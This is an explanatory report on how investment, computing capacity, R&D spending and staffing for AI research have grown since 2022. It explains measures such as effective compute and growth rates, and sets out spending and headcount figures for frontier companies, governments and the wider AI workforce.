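# Growth in AI research investment since 2022 and the pace of capability advances

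## What counts as investment in AI research, and what counts as progress?

Artificial intelligence (AI) research involves designing, training and testing computer systems that can write, program, reason and carry out tasks for people. Its main product is the model, a program that gets its abilities from training on large amounts of data. A small group of frontier companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, develops the most capable general-purpose models. Since 2022, the money, computing power and people devoted to this research have all grown quickly, and the models have become much more capable. How much of the improvement is due to the increased investment is an economic question. It is hard to answer partly because "investment" and "progress" each cover several things that grow at different speeds.

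### What the money figures count

Companies and investors put $581.7 billion into AI companies worldwide in 2025, according to the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), the yearly survey from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI. The total covers mergers and acquisitions, minority stakes, public share offerings, and $344.7 billion of private investment such as venture capital. Only some of this money pays for research. When one firm buys another, for example, the money goes to the acquired firm's shareholders and need not fund any research. The total also leaves out a lot of AI spending. Our World in Data's *Global external corporate deals involving AI companies, by type* (2026), an inflation-adjusted version of the same series, excludes companies' internal research, their data centres, public funding and every publicly traded firm, so it doesn't count Google's research budget.

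Capital expenditure is spending on long-lived assets such as data centres and chips, whatever their owner later uses them for. Much of it in AI comes from the hyperscalers, the few very large cloud companies that build most AI data centres. Microsoft may use a chip it buys this year to train a new model next month and then to answer customers' questions for four years, but its accounts record the purchase the same way for either use.

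Research and development (R&D) spending is a closer measure of investment in AI research. The OECD's *Frascati Manual 2015*, a rulebook for national research statistics, counts an activity as R&D if it is novel, creative, uncertain in its outcome, systematic, and transferable or reproducible. An AI company's R&D spending covers the research staff, data and computing it uses to create new models and methods, but not the cost of serving customers. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D computing in 2024 and about $2 billion on running its models. The $5 billion depends on a guess about accounting. Press reports gave $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research computing, but the $1 billion was one year's share of a cost that OpenAI was writing off over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed two years, so it counted $2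 billion for research computing.

Audited accounts are of limited help in measuring investment in AI research. Anthropic's stock-market filing puts its computing costs for the first half of 2026 at $8.95 billion, including $2.38 billion for serving paying customers. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) estimates from the filing that at least $5.93 billion went on training, research and the company's own use of its models. But Anthropic runs its chips as one shared pool and does not disclose how it divides the costs between uses.

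These sums also overlap, so adding them together counts the same computing hardware more than once. OpenAI, for example, owned almost none in 2024 and rented what it needed in Microsoft's data centres. An investor's dollar could therefore be counted as investment in an AI company, again as R&D spending when OpenAI paid its cloud bill, and a third time as capital expenditure when Microsoft bought the chips.

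Research effort drives the technology forward, and none of these sums measures it directly. It is the combined real quantity of researchers, experimental computing and research labour by AI systems, net of price changes. Suppose a company triples its research budget. If it spends everything on computing and the price of computing halves, it gets six times as much computing. If the whole increase goes into tripled salaries for the same people, it gets no extra research effort. Real budgets lie between these cases, and computing can cost more than staff. According to Epoch AI's figures, the Chinese developer Z.ai spent $183 million on R&D computing and $72 million on staff in the first half of 2025.

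Nobody has a good price index for this mixture, so Our World in Data adjusted its investment series using US consumer prices. The adjusted figures reflect the money's general purchasing power rather than how much research it paid for, and some crucial AI technology has become much cheaper over the period.

### Inputs, intermediate outputs and outcomes

Money, people and computing power are inputs to AI research. Papers, patents and models are intermediate outputs. The outcome is capability, meaning what the best systems can do. Intermediate outputs are easy to count, but they shouldn't be used as a stand-in for capability.

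The number of notable models is a poor measure of progress because it gives a minor release the same weight as a breakthrough. A company with a bigger budget may well prefer one much better model to ten ordinary ones, so more investment need not raise the count. Stanford HAI, using a list that Epoch AI compiles by hand, counts 91 notable models for 2022, 119 for 2023, 98 for 2024 and 95 for 2025. The 2025 count was only four higher than the 2022 count, while the world's AI computing capacity grew about 3.3 times a year, or roughly 36 times in three years.

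Capability is also hard to measure. Two measures are widely used. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is a single score that Epoch AI estimates from many benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks. The time horizon, developed by the evaluation group METR, is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led the ECI in September 2026 with 166 points to 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, but Claude Fable 5.1 led on software engineering alone, 167 to 164. As with chess ratings, differences between ECI scores are meaningful but ratios are not, so progress on the index is measured in points per year.

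Test scores are also an imperfect measure of usefulness. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) separates "narrow" capabilities from "broad" ones. AI systems might get much better at optimising code for AI research while improving more slowly at the wider range of economically valuable work. AI research could therefore accelerate in a given year without a noticeable effect on the economy.

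### Compute and effective compute

Headlines tend to merge three kinds of compute, or computing power. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Experimental compute is the computing used for research, excluding the final training runs of released models. Inference compute is used to run a model after training, either for customers or for the company's own research.

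In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimated that the final runs behind released models took 9.6% of R&D compute spending at OpenAI in 2024 and, over roughly the following year, 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, both Chinese developers. The rest paid for trial runs at various sizes, synthetic data (text that models generate for training other models) and models that were never released. Final runs probably account for a somewhat larger share of the computation performed than of the spending, because experiments leave chips idle more often.

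Because of this split, training compute can fall while research grows. OpenAI used to raise training compute about a hundredfold with each numbered generation of its GPT models, but GPT-5 used less than its predecessor GPT-4.5, as Epoch AI explains in *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5*. OpenAI had taken a smaller model and focused on post-training, the stage in which developers refine a model that has already learned from a large amount of text.

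A smaller training run can produce a better model because methods improve. Algorithmic efficiency measures that improvement as the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a fixed level of capability. If last year's result needs half the compute today, algorithmic efficiency has doubled. *The least understood driver of AI progress* (Ho, 2026) compares OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, from 2025, with GPT-3, from 2020. The two models took about the same training compute, but gpt-oss-20b does substantially better on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam.

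Effective compute joins the two sources of improvement:

effective compute = training compute × algorithmic efficiency

Say a developer trains a model with 10^25 operations. A year later, the developer trains a successor with twice as many operations, using methods that are twice as efficient. The successor has four times the effective compute, because matching it with the old methods would have taken 4 × 10^25 operations.

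Ho acknowledges that much of what the literature calls algorithmic progress may come from better training data, which makes the name a little misleading. The efficiency gain can also vary with scale. In one set of experiments that Ho discusses, a modern Transformer (the design behind today's language models) was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design, the LSTM, at 10^15 operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16 operations. When a gain depends on scale like this, a developer who merely trains larger models will appear to have found better algorithms.

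### Growth rates

Most of the quantities above grow exponentially. "Three times a year" means that the quantity triples every twelve months. If the growth is smooth, the quantity after t years is e^(gt) times its starting value, where g is the continuous growth rate. For tripling, g = ln 3 = 1.10. The doubling time is ln 2 divided by g, or 0.693 / 1.10 = 0.63 years, about 7.6 months.

| Growth per year | Continuous rate | Doubling time | Growth over three years |
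|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 0.26 | 32 months | 2.2 times |
| 2 times | 0.69 | 12 months | 8 times |
| 3 times | 1.10 | 7.6 months | 27 times |
| 4 times | 1.39 | 6 months | 64 times |
| 10 times | 2.30 | 3.6 months | 1,000 times |

Writers switch between these forms without warning. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) collects three estimates of how fast algorithmic efficiency improves: about fourfold a year, about threefold a year, and a halving of the required compute every eight months, which is equivalent to 2.8-fold a year. Long-run totals can also be converted to yearly rates. Cunningham and colleagues note that algorithmic progress cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 model, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. Dividing ln 700 = 6.55 by seven years gives a continuous rate of 0.94 a year, or a gain of about 2.5-fold a year.

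Continuous rates are also convenient because they add when the quantities multiply. If training compute grows fourfold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold, effective compute grows twelvefold, a rate of 1.39 + 1.10 = 2.49. Similarly, the growth rate of spending equals the growth rate of the real quantity plus that of its price. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* puts OpenAI's compute budget for 2026 at about $50 billion, roughly triple the 2025 figure, which is a rate of 1.10 in dollars. If the price of computing fell by 20% over the year, the real quantity grew 3.75-fold, a rate of 1.32.

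Growth rates matter more than totals here, partly because nearly every total is wrong. A series that captures only half of all R&D spending understates the level by a factor of two, but it still gives the right growth rate as long as it keeps capturing half. If that share changes, as it does for AI companies, the growth rate is wrong too. Rates also matter more because progress is itself a rate. Knowing that a budget is $50 billion doesn't help much in predicting whether efficiency will double faster next year than it did this year. The standard economic model of research links the long-run growth rate of technology to the growth rate of research effort, so those are the rates to compare.

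### The field in 2022

By 2022 the leading language models could already write fluent prose and working code, though few people outside the industry had tried one. Developers improved them mainly by making them larger. Ho found in *Algorithmic progress in language models* that better algorithms contributed less than growth in compute over the decade to 2023. Developers were also fairly open about what they built. Google stated that its 2022 PaLM model had 540 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. Stanford HAI observes that reported parameter counts have since flattened, largely because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose them for several of their biggest models. Outsiders now have to estimate much of this information.

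Money, meanwhile, was retreating. Corporate investment in AI dropped from $360.7 billion in 2021 to $253.3 billion in 2022, by Stanford HAI's count.

OpenAI released ChatGPT, a free website where anyone could converse with a language model, on 30 November 2022. Generative AI, which produces text and images, reached about 53% of the population within three years of its mass-market debut, spreading faster than the personal computer or the internet had. That demand gave investors and hyperscalers a commercial reason to pay for far more computing, so most accounts of the boom start with ChatGPT's release. Annual figures for 2022 can also serve as a baseline, since ChatGPT was available for only the last month of that year.

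However, 2022 does not mark a clean break. Corporate investment fell again in 2023, to $201 billion, and did not return to its 2022 level until 2024. One break in the growth of AI papers came before the release.

### Speeding up or keeping going

The central question is whether faster-growing inputs speed up progress or only sustain it. Cunningham and colleagues point out that in industries from agriculture to semiconductors, a steady rate of improvement has required ever more research, because each advance makes the next one harder to find. If AI is like that, research effort that triples every year would only keep progress at a constant pace, and a flat budget would slow it. Progress would speed up permanently only if effort grew faster, say quadrupling every year instead of tripling, or if AI systems began to supply enough of the effort themselves.

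## How much money goes into AI research, and how fast has it grown?

Investment in AI companies worldwide grew by about a third a year between 2022 and 2025. Hyperscalers have recently raised their capital expenditure by about 70% a year, and OpenAI's and Anthropic's computing costs have grown three- to fourfold a year. The measures closest to research have grown fastest, so the broad totals don't reliably show how quickly research effort has risen.

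### Corporate and private investment

The broadest measure is Stanford HAI's corporate investment total, which was $581.7 billion in 2025. Funding rounds for private companies made up 59% of it, and most of the rest was mergers and acquisitions, although news accounts sometimes call the whole amount "private investment". Amounts in the table are in billions of US dollars.

| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Average growth per year |
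|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All corporate investment | 253.3 | 201.0 | 253.0 | 581.7 | 1.32 times |
| Private investment | 113.0 | 104.3 | 151.5 | 344.7 | 1.45 times |
| Mergers and acquisitions | 121.4 | 82.3 | 92.2 | 214.4 | 1.21 times |

Corporate investment was the same in 2024 as in 2022, so all of the growth behind these averages came in 2025. Anyone judging research effort by this series in early 2025 would have concluded that little had changed since ChatGPT, although the world's AI computing capacity had grown roughly tenfold by then. The growth rate also depends heavily on the starting year. Measured from the 2021 peak of $360.7 billion, it is only 13% a year.

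A few very large deals now drive the private total. Investors made 28 deals worth more than $1 billion each in 2025, up from 15 the year before, and OpenAI's $40 billion round equaled about 12% of all private AI investment that year. A company that raises this much may take years to spend it, which is one reason the annual totals fluctuate. American companies received $285.9 billion of the 2025 total and Chinese companies $12.4 billion.

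Stanford HAI also sorts private investment by purpose, but none of its categories covers research alone. The largest, at $143.2 billion, combines AI infrastructure, models, research and governance.

### Capital expenditure

In April, Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) put the hyperscalers' AI capital expenditure for the year at nearly $700 billion. By October, spending forecasts from Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft totaled $720–740 billion, compared with at least $640 billion in January, according to Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026). Amazon expects to spend $220 billion of that, though some will go to warehouses and delivery.

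The four companies spent over $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, which Fitzgerald calculates was 84% of what they spent in all of 2024. That puts their 2024 spending at about $250 billion. If they spend $730 billion in 2026, their spending will have grown by about 70% a year since 2024, which matches the trend in Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

Even these figures, which come from public companies, vary by source. PYMNTS's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff* adds Oracle to the same four companies and reports that spending on property and equipment rose 118% in a year, from $105.8 billion to $230.4 billion. Fitzgerald's growth rate for the four is 84%. Oracle can't account for the whole difference, because Fitzgerald's figures imply that the four companies spent about $114 billion a year earlier, more than PYMNTS found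 for all five. The two must be using different definitions of capital spending.

Stanford HAI's figure for Google's capital expenditure in 2025, more than $150 billion, looks wrong. Google's parent company, Alphabet, expects to spend $195–205 billion in 2026, and *雲端三大廠喊增資本支出*, a report from the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網, describes the top of that range as more than twice the 2025 amount. Google must then have spent less than $103 billion in 2025.

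Capital expenditure pays for much more than chips. A typical data centre drawing one gigawatt of power costs $38 billion to build and equip, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, and servers account for 60% of its total cost of ownership. Delivery timing also affects the yearly totals. Microsoft had not changed its plans, but it cut its 2026 forecast by $5 billion in October because outside suppliers delivered capacity late.

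### Computing capacity

Computing capacity has grown faster than spending, partly because each generation of chips provides more computing per dollar. Stanford HAI puts the world total at 17.1 million H100-equivalents and its growth since 2022 at 3.3 times a year. An H100-equivalent is the capacity of one Nvidia H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* converts other chips to this unit by their peak speed at 8-bit operations, a low-precision kind of arithmetic common in AI. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as the H100 by this measure, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

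Counts of AI chips are rough because chip companies seldom disclose exact sales. Most of Epoch AI's 90% confidence intervals span a factor of about two. Its estimates are most reliable for Nvidia and least reliable for Amazon's Trainium chips. Epoch AI tries to count chips on delivery, even if nobody has installed them yet, and doesn't subtract chips that have gone out of service. Its data begin in 2022 for Nvidia, 2023 for Google and 2024 for Amazon, AMD and Huawei, so some of the measured growth in the early years probably comes from the database covering more manufacturers.

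Growth has also slowed. The capacity added each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023, when Nvidia's H100 met the demand ChatGPT had created, but Epoch AI finds that it has grown only about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. The total stock includes earlier additions, so its growth rate takes time to fall to that level. If companies add 1 unit of capacity in the first year and 2.5 times as much each year after that, the stock grows 3.5-fold, then 2.8-fold, then 2.6-fold. The real stock seems to be following this pattern, as Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that it grew 2.6-fold over the latest year. The 3.3-fold figure is an average that includes the 2023 surge, so 2.6 is the better guide to current growth.

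Additions to computing capacity may be slowing further, but the evidence isn't statistically significant, and any slowdown may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next chips, Rubin, arrive in volume. Raw operations per second can understate what newer hardware does. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents (models that carry out long tasks with some independence) grew 4.6-fold in the same year that raw capacity grew 2.6-fold.

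Better chips explain only part of the gap between growth in spending and growth in capacity. AI chips have historically become about 30% more cost-effective each year, so a 1.7-fold rise in spending should increase the capacity bought each year about 2.2-fold (1.7 × 1.3), but newly installed capacity grew 2.7-fold in 2025. Hyperscalers may have put a rising share of their capital budgets into AI chips, which would help explain the rest.

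### Who uses the chips

Only a minority of this capacity went to the companies that develop the leading models. Epoch AI's best evidence is for OpenAI, which disclosed how much electrical power its rented data centres could draw: 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Given the likely mix of chips, that is about 100,000, 400,000 and 1.7 million H100-equivalents. OpenAI therefore had 10–15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. Anthropic probably had a little over 1 million H100-equivalents, and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had 600,000 to 700,000.

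These three companies together had 20–30% of the world total. The range is wide partly because nobody knows how many of the chips sold by then were running. Manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents, but only 16 million were running if installation takes three months, and only 12 million if it takes six.

Google owned about a quarter of the world's AI compute, more than any other company. About half of its machine-learning capacity served Google Cloud, which rents computing to outside customers and runs Google's own models for businesses. Google DeepMind, its AI laboratory, shared the other half with internal services such as recommender systems, which select what to show each user. Epoch AI estimates DeepMind's compute at between 1 and 2.5 million H100-equivalents. Meta owned roughly a tenth of the world's AI compute, and outside estimates from mid-2025 suggest that it used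 about half of its chips to select posts and advertisements. The top five AI developers, including the laboratories at Google and Meta, probably used less than half of the world's AI compute.

The rest went to many other users. Epoch AI doesn't attempt a full breakdown, but they probably include smaller developers of language models, companies running models that anyone can download, and people working on images, sound, biology and robotics. Many of these fields use the same Transformer design as the leading language models, so chatbots weren't the only source of demand for AI hardware. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their compute, so how much they can use depends on their revenue and funding, while hyperscalers could buy chips with profits from much older businesses.

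The two companies' share of the world's computing power is rising quickly. OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year through 2025, while the world's stock tripled each year. At those rates, a company's share doubles in about two and a half years, which can't continue for long. So far, though, the compute available for frontier research has grown faster than world capacity.

### What frontier companies spend

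Anthropic's spending is the best documented of any frontier company because it has filed to sell shares to the public. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. The 2026 figure is equivalent to close to $40 billion a year, a 92-fold increase in a little over three years. Epoch AI estimates that this spending has grown about fourfold a year, compared with threefold for OpenAI.

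The growth has been uneven. Anthropic spent $7.33 billion on compute and infrastructure in 2025, about three times as much as in 2024, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic's IPO prospectus shows sweeping AI vision, surging costs* (2026). Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* reports that this spending was $14.4 billion, or 329%, higher in the first nine months of 2026 than a year earlier, which implies a 4.3-fold rise from about $4.4 billion to $18.8 billion. The first half of 2026 accounted for $8.95 billion, so the third quarter alone cost more than the first two combined.

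Some of that spending covered higher prices rather than extra computing. When Anthropic runs short of capacity, it buys more on short-term contracts, which it told investors usually cost more per unit. Epoch AI found that the hourly price of renting AI chips had risen about 30% by May 2026. Dollar figures for this year therefore overstate growth in the computing researchers could use, even though chips have become cheaper over the longer run.

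A growing share of Anthropic's compute goes to research. Tom's Hardware estimates that training, research and internal use cost at least $1.20 billion in the first half of 2025, about half the compute bill, and made up about two-thirds of a much larger bill a year later. Spending on these uses grew almost fivefold over that year, while the cost of serving paying customers grew 2.3-fold. The estimate slightly overstates research spending because "internal use" includes Anthropic's staff using Claude for ordinary office work.

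Research took a shrinking share of OpenAI's costs while it was taking a growing share of Anthropic's compute. The journalist Zitron (2026), in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*, published figures from OpenAI's audited statements, which the Financial Times verified. R&D spending rose about 2.5-fold, from $7.81 billion in 2024 to $19.18 billion in 2025. Total costs rose faster, from $12.48 billion to $34 billion, because sales and marketing spending grew fivefold, so R&D fell from 63% of costs to 56%. Given this difference between the two companies, total compute spending is an unreliable proxy for research spending.

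According to the same accounts, OpenAI paid Microsoft, its main cloud provider, $17.2 billion in 2025 and recorded $10.59 billion of that, or 62%, as R&D. Zitron thinks the R&D payments were most likely for training models. If the same share applied to all of OpenAI's computing, its research used roughly 6–9% of the world's working AI compute.

Spending estimates for companies that publish no accounts usually rely on leaks to the press, which can be very inaccurate. Before Anthropic's filing became public, Epoch AI used press reports to estimate the company's total 2025 expenses at $9.7 billion. The prospectus gives $12.65 billion. Spending by Google and Meta is even harder to estimate, because their public accounts don't separate the cost of frontier AI research from the rest of the business.

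### What the research money buys

Most of a frontier company's research money goes to computing. Epoch AI has broken down the spending of three developers, shown here in millions of US dollars with each item's share of total expenses. The Chinese developers' figures come from stock-market documents. Anthropic's come from the press reports whose figures turned out to be too low, and they don't separate staff from other costs.

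| | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, January–September 2025 | Z.ai, January–June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R&D compute | 4,100 (42%) | 142 (45%) | 183 (59%) |
| Inference compute | 2,700 (28%) | 38 (12%) | 9 (3%) |
| Staff | 2,900 (30%), including other costs | 48 (15%) | 72 (23%) |
| Other | counted with staff | 86 (27%) | 48 (15%) |

MiniMax spent three times as much on R&D compute as on all its employees, and Z.ai spent two and a half times as much. The gap between spending on compute and spending on researchers must be wider, because the staff figures also include salespeople and managers. OpenAI seems to have a similar split. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024, which is 64% of the R&D spending in OpenAI's accounts for that year and leaves at most $2.8 billion for researchers, data and everything else. The 64% is approximate because the two figures come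 from different sources and may follow different accounting rules.

Final training runs take only a small part of that computing, about $500 million of the $5 billion at OpenAI in 2024. No company reports this split, so Denain and Wu had to work it out. They took each Chinese company's R&D compute spending over a year and compared it with the estimated cost of training the models it released over a year that started and ended one quarter later, since developers pay for most of the work before a release. The cost of a training run is

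cost = operations ÷ (peak operations per second × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

where utilisation is the fraction of a chip's peak speed that the run achieves, and 3,600 is the number of seconds in an hour. Take a run of 10^25 operations on chips with a peak of 9.89 × 10^14 operations per second, the speed that Denain and Wu used for most models. At 25% utilisation the run needs 11.2 million chip-hours. At $2 an hour it costs about $22 million. Nobody outside the companies knows the true utilisation or price, so Denain and Wu assumed a range for each (15–35% for the main stage of training, and $1.50–3.00 an hour) and repeated the calculation 50,000 times with values drawn from those ranges.

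MiniMax had the highest share of the three companies, 22.6%, but that figure is uncertain because much of it comes from one video model, Hailuo 02, whose training could have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share drops to 12.2%, close to the other two. This lower figure is a slight underestimate because it excludes the cost of training the Hailuo models but leaves the cost of researching them in the total.

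The split matters for competition. A company at the frontier has to pay for many experiments that fail. A company further behind can read published papers, study its rivals' models or train on their output, so it should need fewer experiments and spend more of its budget on final runs. MiniMax fits this prediction. Anthropic has accused it of extracting more than 13 million exchanges from Claude to train its own models. Z.ai doesn't fit, since it trails the frontier but its split is close to OpenAI's. Denain and Wu acknowledge that three companies are too few to confirm or reject the prediction.

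The reported cost of training a famous model understates investment in AI research because it leaves out most of what the developer spent learning how to train it. If final training runs still took about a tenth of OpenAI's research compute in 2025, those runs used less than 1% of the world's AI compute.

### Public and academic funding

Governments spend far less on AI than these companies do. According to Stanford HAI, US federal agencies awarded about $20.4 billion in AI-related contracts and grants from 2013 to 2024, an average of $1.7 billion a year. OpenAI spent nearly as much as that twelve-year total on R&D in 2025 alone. The federal figure is only a rough measure of research spending, because it may include contracts for software that an agency just wants to use, and it leaves out work by the government's own scientists.

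The National Science Foundation (NSF), a major funder of American university research, had a budget of about $9 billion in fiscal year 2024. OpenAI spent more than twice that on R&D in 2025, and the gap in AI spending is wider still because the NSF's budget covers all fields of science. Public and private money may also serve different purposes. University grants often pay for students and for basic research that anyone can read, while a frontier company spends mostly on chips and keeps many of its results private.

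European governments have spent less still. Their public AI contracts came to about $3.7 billion over 2013–2024, including $1.6 billion in the United Kingdom, $505 million in Germany and $320 million in France. In 2024, the UK committed $454.4 million, more than four times its average over the previous eleven years, and Germany committed $206.6 million, more than seven times its earlier average. One large contract can cause a jump like that in a small budget, so a single year doesn't establish a growth rate. In February 2025 the European Commission launched InvestAI, which aims to mobilise €200 billion, most of it private, and includes a €20 billion fund for very large AI computing centres. These sums are much bigger, but they are targets and aren't comparable with money that governments have already committed in contracts.

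Investment in China is the hardest to measure. The government invests through guidance funds, which it sets up both to earn financial returns and to advance its strategic aims. Stanford HAI estimates that these funds put $184 billion into AI companies between 2000 and 2023, about nine times the American total for contracts and grants. In March 2025 China announced another state fund of $138 billion for AI and other advanced technologies. But guidance funds buy stakes in companies, which may spend the money on factories or marketing, so these investments resemble venture capital more than research grants. Still, because of these funds, the $12.4 billion of private investment in Chinese AI companies in 2025 probably far understates the money available to them.

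Because computing accounts for so much of the cost of AI research, some governments have started to provide it directly. In January 2024, the NSF began a pilot of the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), which gives academics access to computers, data and models contributed by federal agencies and companies. The federal task force that planned the full version estimated in January 2023 that NAIRR would cost $2.6 billion over six years, about half of what OpenAI spent on research computing in 2024.

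## How many people do AI research, and how is the work divided between universities and companies?

OpenAI and Anthropic have more than doubled their staff each year on average, but their computing power has grown even faster. Few of the jobs they advertise are in research. Universities write about two-thirds of AI papers, while companies build nearly all of the leading models.

### Headcounts at frontier companies

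Anthropic's stock-market filing gives the firmest headcount for any frontier company. Anthropic's staff grew from about 940 at the end of 2024 to 5,300 on 30 September 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires*. That is growth of about 2.7 times a year, the same rate as the increase of about 170% over the last twelve months of that period.

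According to press reports, OpenAI had 770 employees in November 2023 and 4,500 by March 2026. The later figure comes from The Indian Express' *OpenAI to nearly double workforce to 8,000 by end-2026*, which relays a Financial Times report that cites two unnamed people. Between those dates, the workforce grew by a factor of about 2.1 a year. OpenAI's plan to reach 8,000 employees by the end of 2026 would continue that trend. Business Chief's *Inside OpenAI's Plans to Keep Pace with Competitors* notes that the plan required adding about 12 people a day.

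Estimates made in 2025 disagreed. Market-research firms such as RocketReach, PitchBook and LeadIQ sell headcount figures but don't fully explain their methods, which may include compiling data from LinkedIn profiles and company surveys. Epoch AI's *AI companies* database relies on company statements and press reports instead. The table compares annual growth in these two kinds of data with growth in the counts above.

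| | Market-research data, to 2025 | Press-based data, to 2025 | Counts published in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2.0 times | 1.7 times | 2.1 times |
| Anthropic | 2.4 times | 3 times | 2.7 times |

The market-research firms estimated headcount less accurately than growth. They put OpenAI at about 7,400 employees in 2025, far more than the 4,500 it had in March 2026. They were closer on Anthropic, estimating about 2,300 employees, compared with the roughly 1,960 implied by the filing. For OpenAI, the market-research and press figures agreed until the end of 2023, after which the market-research figures rose to about double the press figures. Nobody has explained the gap, but contractors may account for some of it, since Epoch AI tries to count only full-time, permanent staff and exclude people such as part-time data workers.

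A headcount in today's news may also be months old, as Epoch AI points out. If Anthropic's headcount grows by a factor of 2.7 each year, a six-month-old count is almost 40% too low.

Google DeepMind had about 6,700 employees in 2025 and was growing by a factor of about 1.4 a year, but these figures are based on sparse data. They also aren't comparable with OpenAI's, because Google employs many of the support staff that an independent company has to hire. Some of the apparent growth may be reorganisation, since Google formed today's DeepMind by merging the original company with Google Brain, another of its research groups.

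### Research staff

Most of the people these companies are hiring won't do research. Denain and Hutcheson (2026, *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*) sorted the open roles at the leading developers in early March 2026. Research made up 12% of open roles at Anthropic and 7% at OpenAI. Sales and related work was the largest category at both companies, having risen in a year from 17% to 31% at Anthropic and from 18% to 28% at OpenAI. Much of that increase was in technical jobs that help customers use AI.

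DeepMind looks quite different, with 36% of its open roles in research and only 6% in sales, according to Lindsay's *Three AI Labs, 708 Open Roles, And a Glimpse of the Future*. Google's sales force already sells DeepMind's models. Lindsay puts sales at about 40% of open roles at both Anthropic and OpenAI, so Lindsay's categories may not match Denain and Hutcheson's.

The mix of jobs a company advertises can differ a lot from the mix of staff it has. One advertisement for a research engineer may lead to ten hires or none. Some engineers outside the research category also build the systems that experiments run on. Still, growth in total headcount could considerably overstate growth in research staff. If 40% of Anthropic's 1,960 employees did research in September 2025 (about 780 people), and 12% of the 3,340 it added over the next year went into research (about 400), its research staff would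 have grown 1.5-fold while its total staff grew 2.7-fold. The 40% is made up, but research staff would grow more slowly than total staff from any starting share above 12%.

Computing power has grown faster than either. OpenAI had about 130 H100-equivalents per employee at the end of 2023. Dividing its capacity at the end of 2025 by its March 2026 headcount gives nearly 380. A researcher there can probably run far more experiments now, even after allowing for the computing that serves customers. But if ideas and supervision also limit research, total research effort has grown less than computing power has. Headcounts also leave out the work of AI systems, which is now substantial. Claude wrote 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's code in September 2026, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*.

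### Does fast hiring lower average experience?

Fast growth shortens the average time employees have spent at a company. If staff numbers grow at a continuous rate g and nobody leaves, the share of employees who joined within the last t years is 1 − e^(−gt), and the average time since joining is 1/g. At Anthropic's growth rate of 2.7 times a year, g is 0.99, so 63% of employees have been there less than a year and the average is about twelve months. The average is about sixteen months at OpenAI's rate of 2.1 times a year and about three years at DeepMind's rate of 1.4. Departures shorten these averages because the company must also hire replacements.

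However, a new employee can be a very experienced researcher, and the limited evidence suggests that companies prefer experienced researchers. *AIS Hiring Snapshot*, a survey of job postings at AI safety organisations, found few roles open to people early in their careers. Only 11 of the 69 postings stated a minimum number of years of experience, and their median was four. Anthropic's postings, most of which are not for safety work, had a similar share of early-career roles. This evidence is weak because the sample is tiny and employers often ignore their own requirements, but it gives no sign that companies are mostly hiring beginners.

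If the total number of AI researchers grows quickly, most of the additional people must be new to AI, although some will bring experience from physics, mathematics or software engineering. A single company can keep its average experience high by hiring from rivals and universities, but the field as a whole can't. Fast hiring also takes up existing staff's time, because they have to interview candidates and teach new hires how the company works. If staff doubles, research output should therefore less than double at first.

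### The wider workforce

Frontier companies employ only a small share of the people who work on AI. Stanford HAI uses a database from the firm Zeki, which finds people through their papers, datasets, patents and models. In 2025 the database listed 220,520 AI authors and inventors in the United States, 50,460 in India, 48,520 in Germany and 34,370 in the United Kingdom. The total for the 21 countries in Stanford HAI's figures is about 523,000, with 42% in the United States. Switzerland and Singapore have the most relative to population, at about 110 per 100,000 inhabitants each, compared with 65 in the United States.

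The true world total must be much higher, because the data leave out people in China, where developers made 30 of the 95 notable models of 2025. Coverage elsewhere looks uneven. Zeki finds fewer people in Japan than in Singapore, which is hard to believe because Japan has about twenty times the population. The count also includes people who apply AI to fields such as healthcare, so it is broader than what OpenAI would mean by "AI researcher".

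About 42% of the Americans in the database, or roughly 93,000 people, have a doctorate, compared with 51% in the United Kingdom and 19% in India. These figures count doctorates earned over decades, not the number universities award each year. Supply can't grow quickly because a doctorate usually takes four to six years. Students who started one because of ChatGPT's release in late 2022 are only now beginning to finish. Until they do, a company that wants more people with doctorates has to attract them from other employers or other fields. It can also hire people without one, such as the 34% of Americans in the database whose highest qualification is a master's degree.

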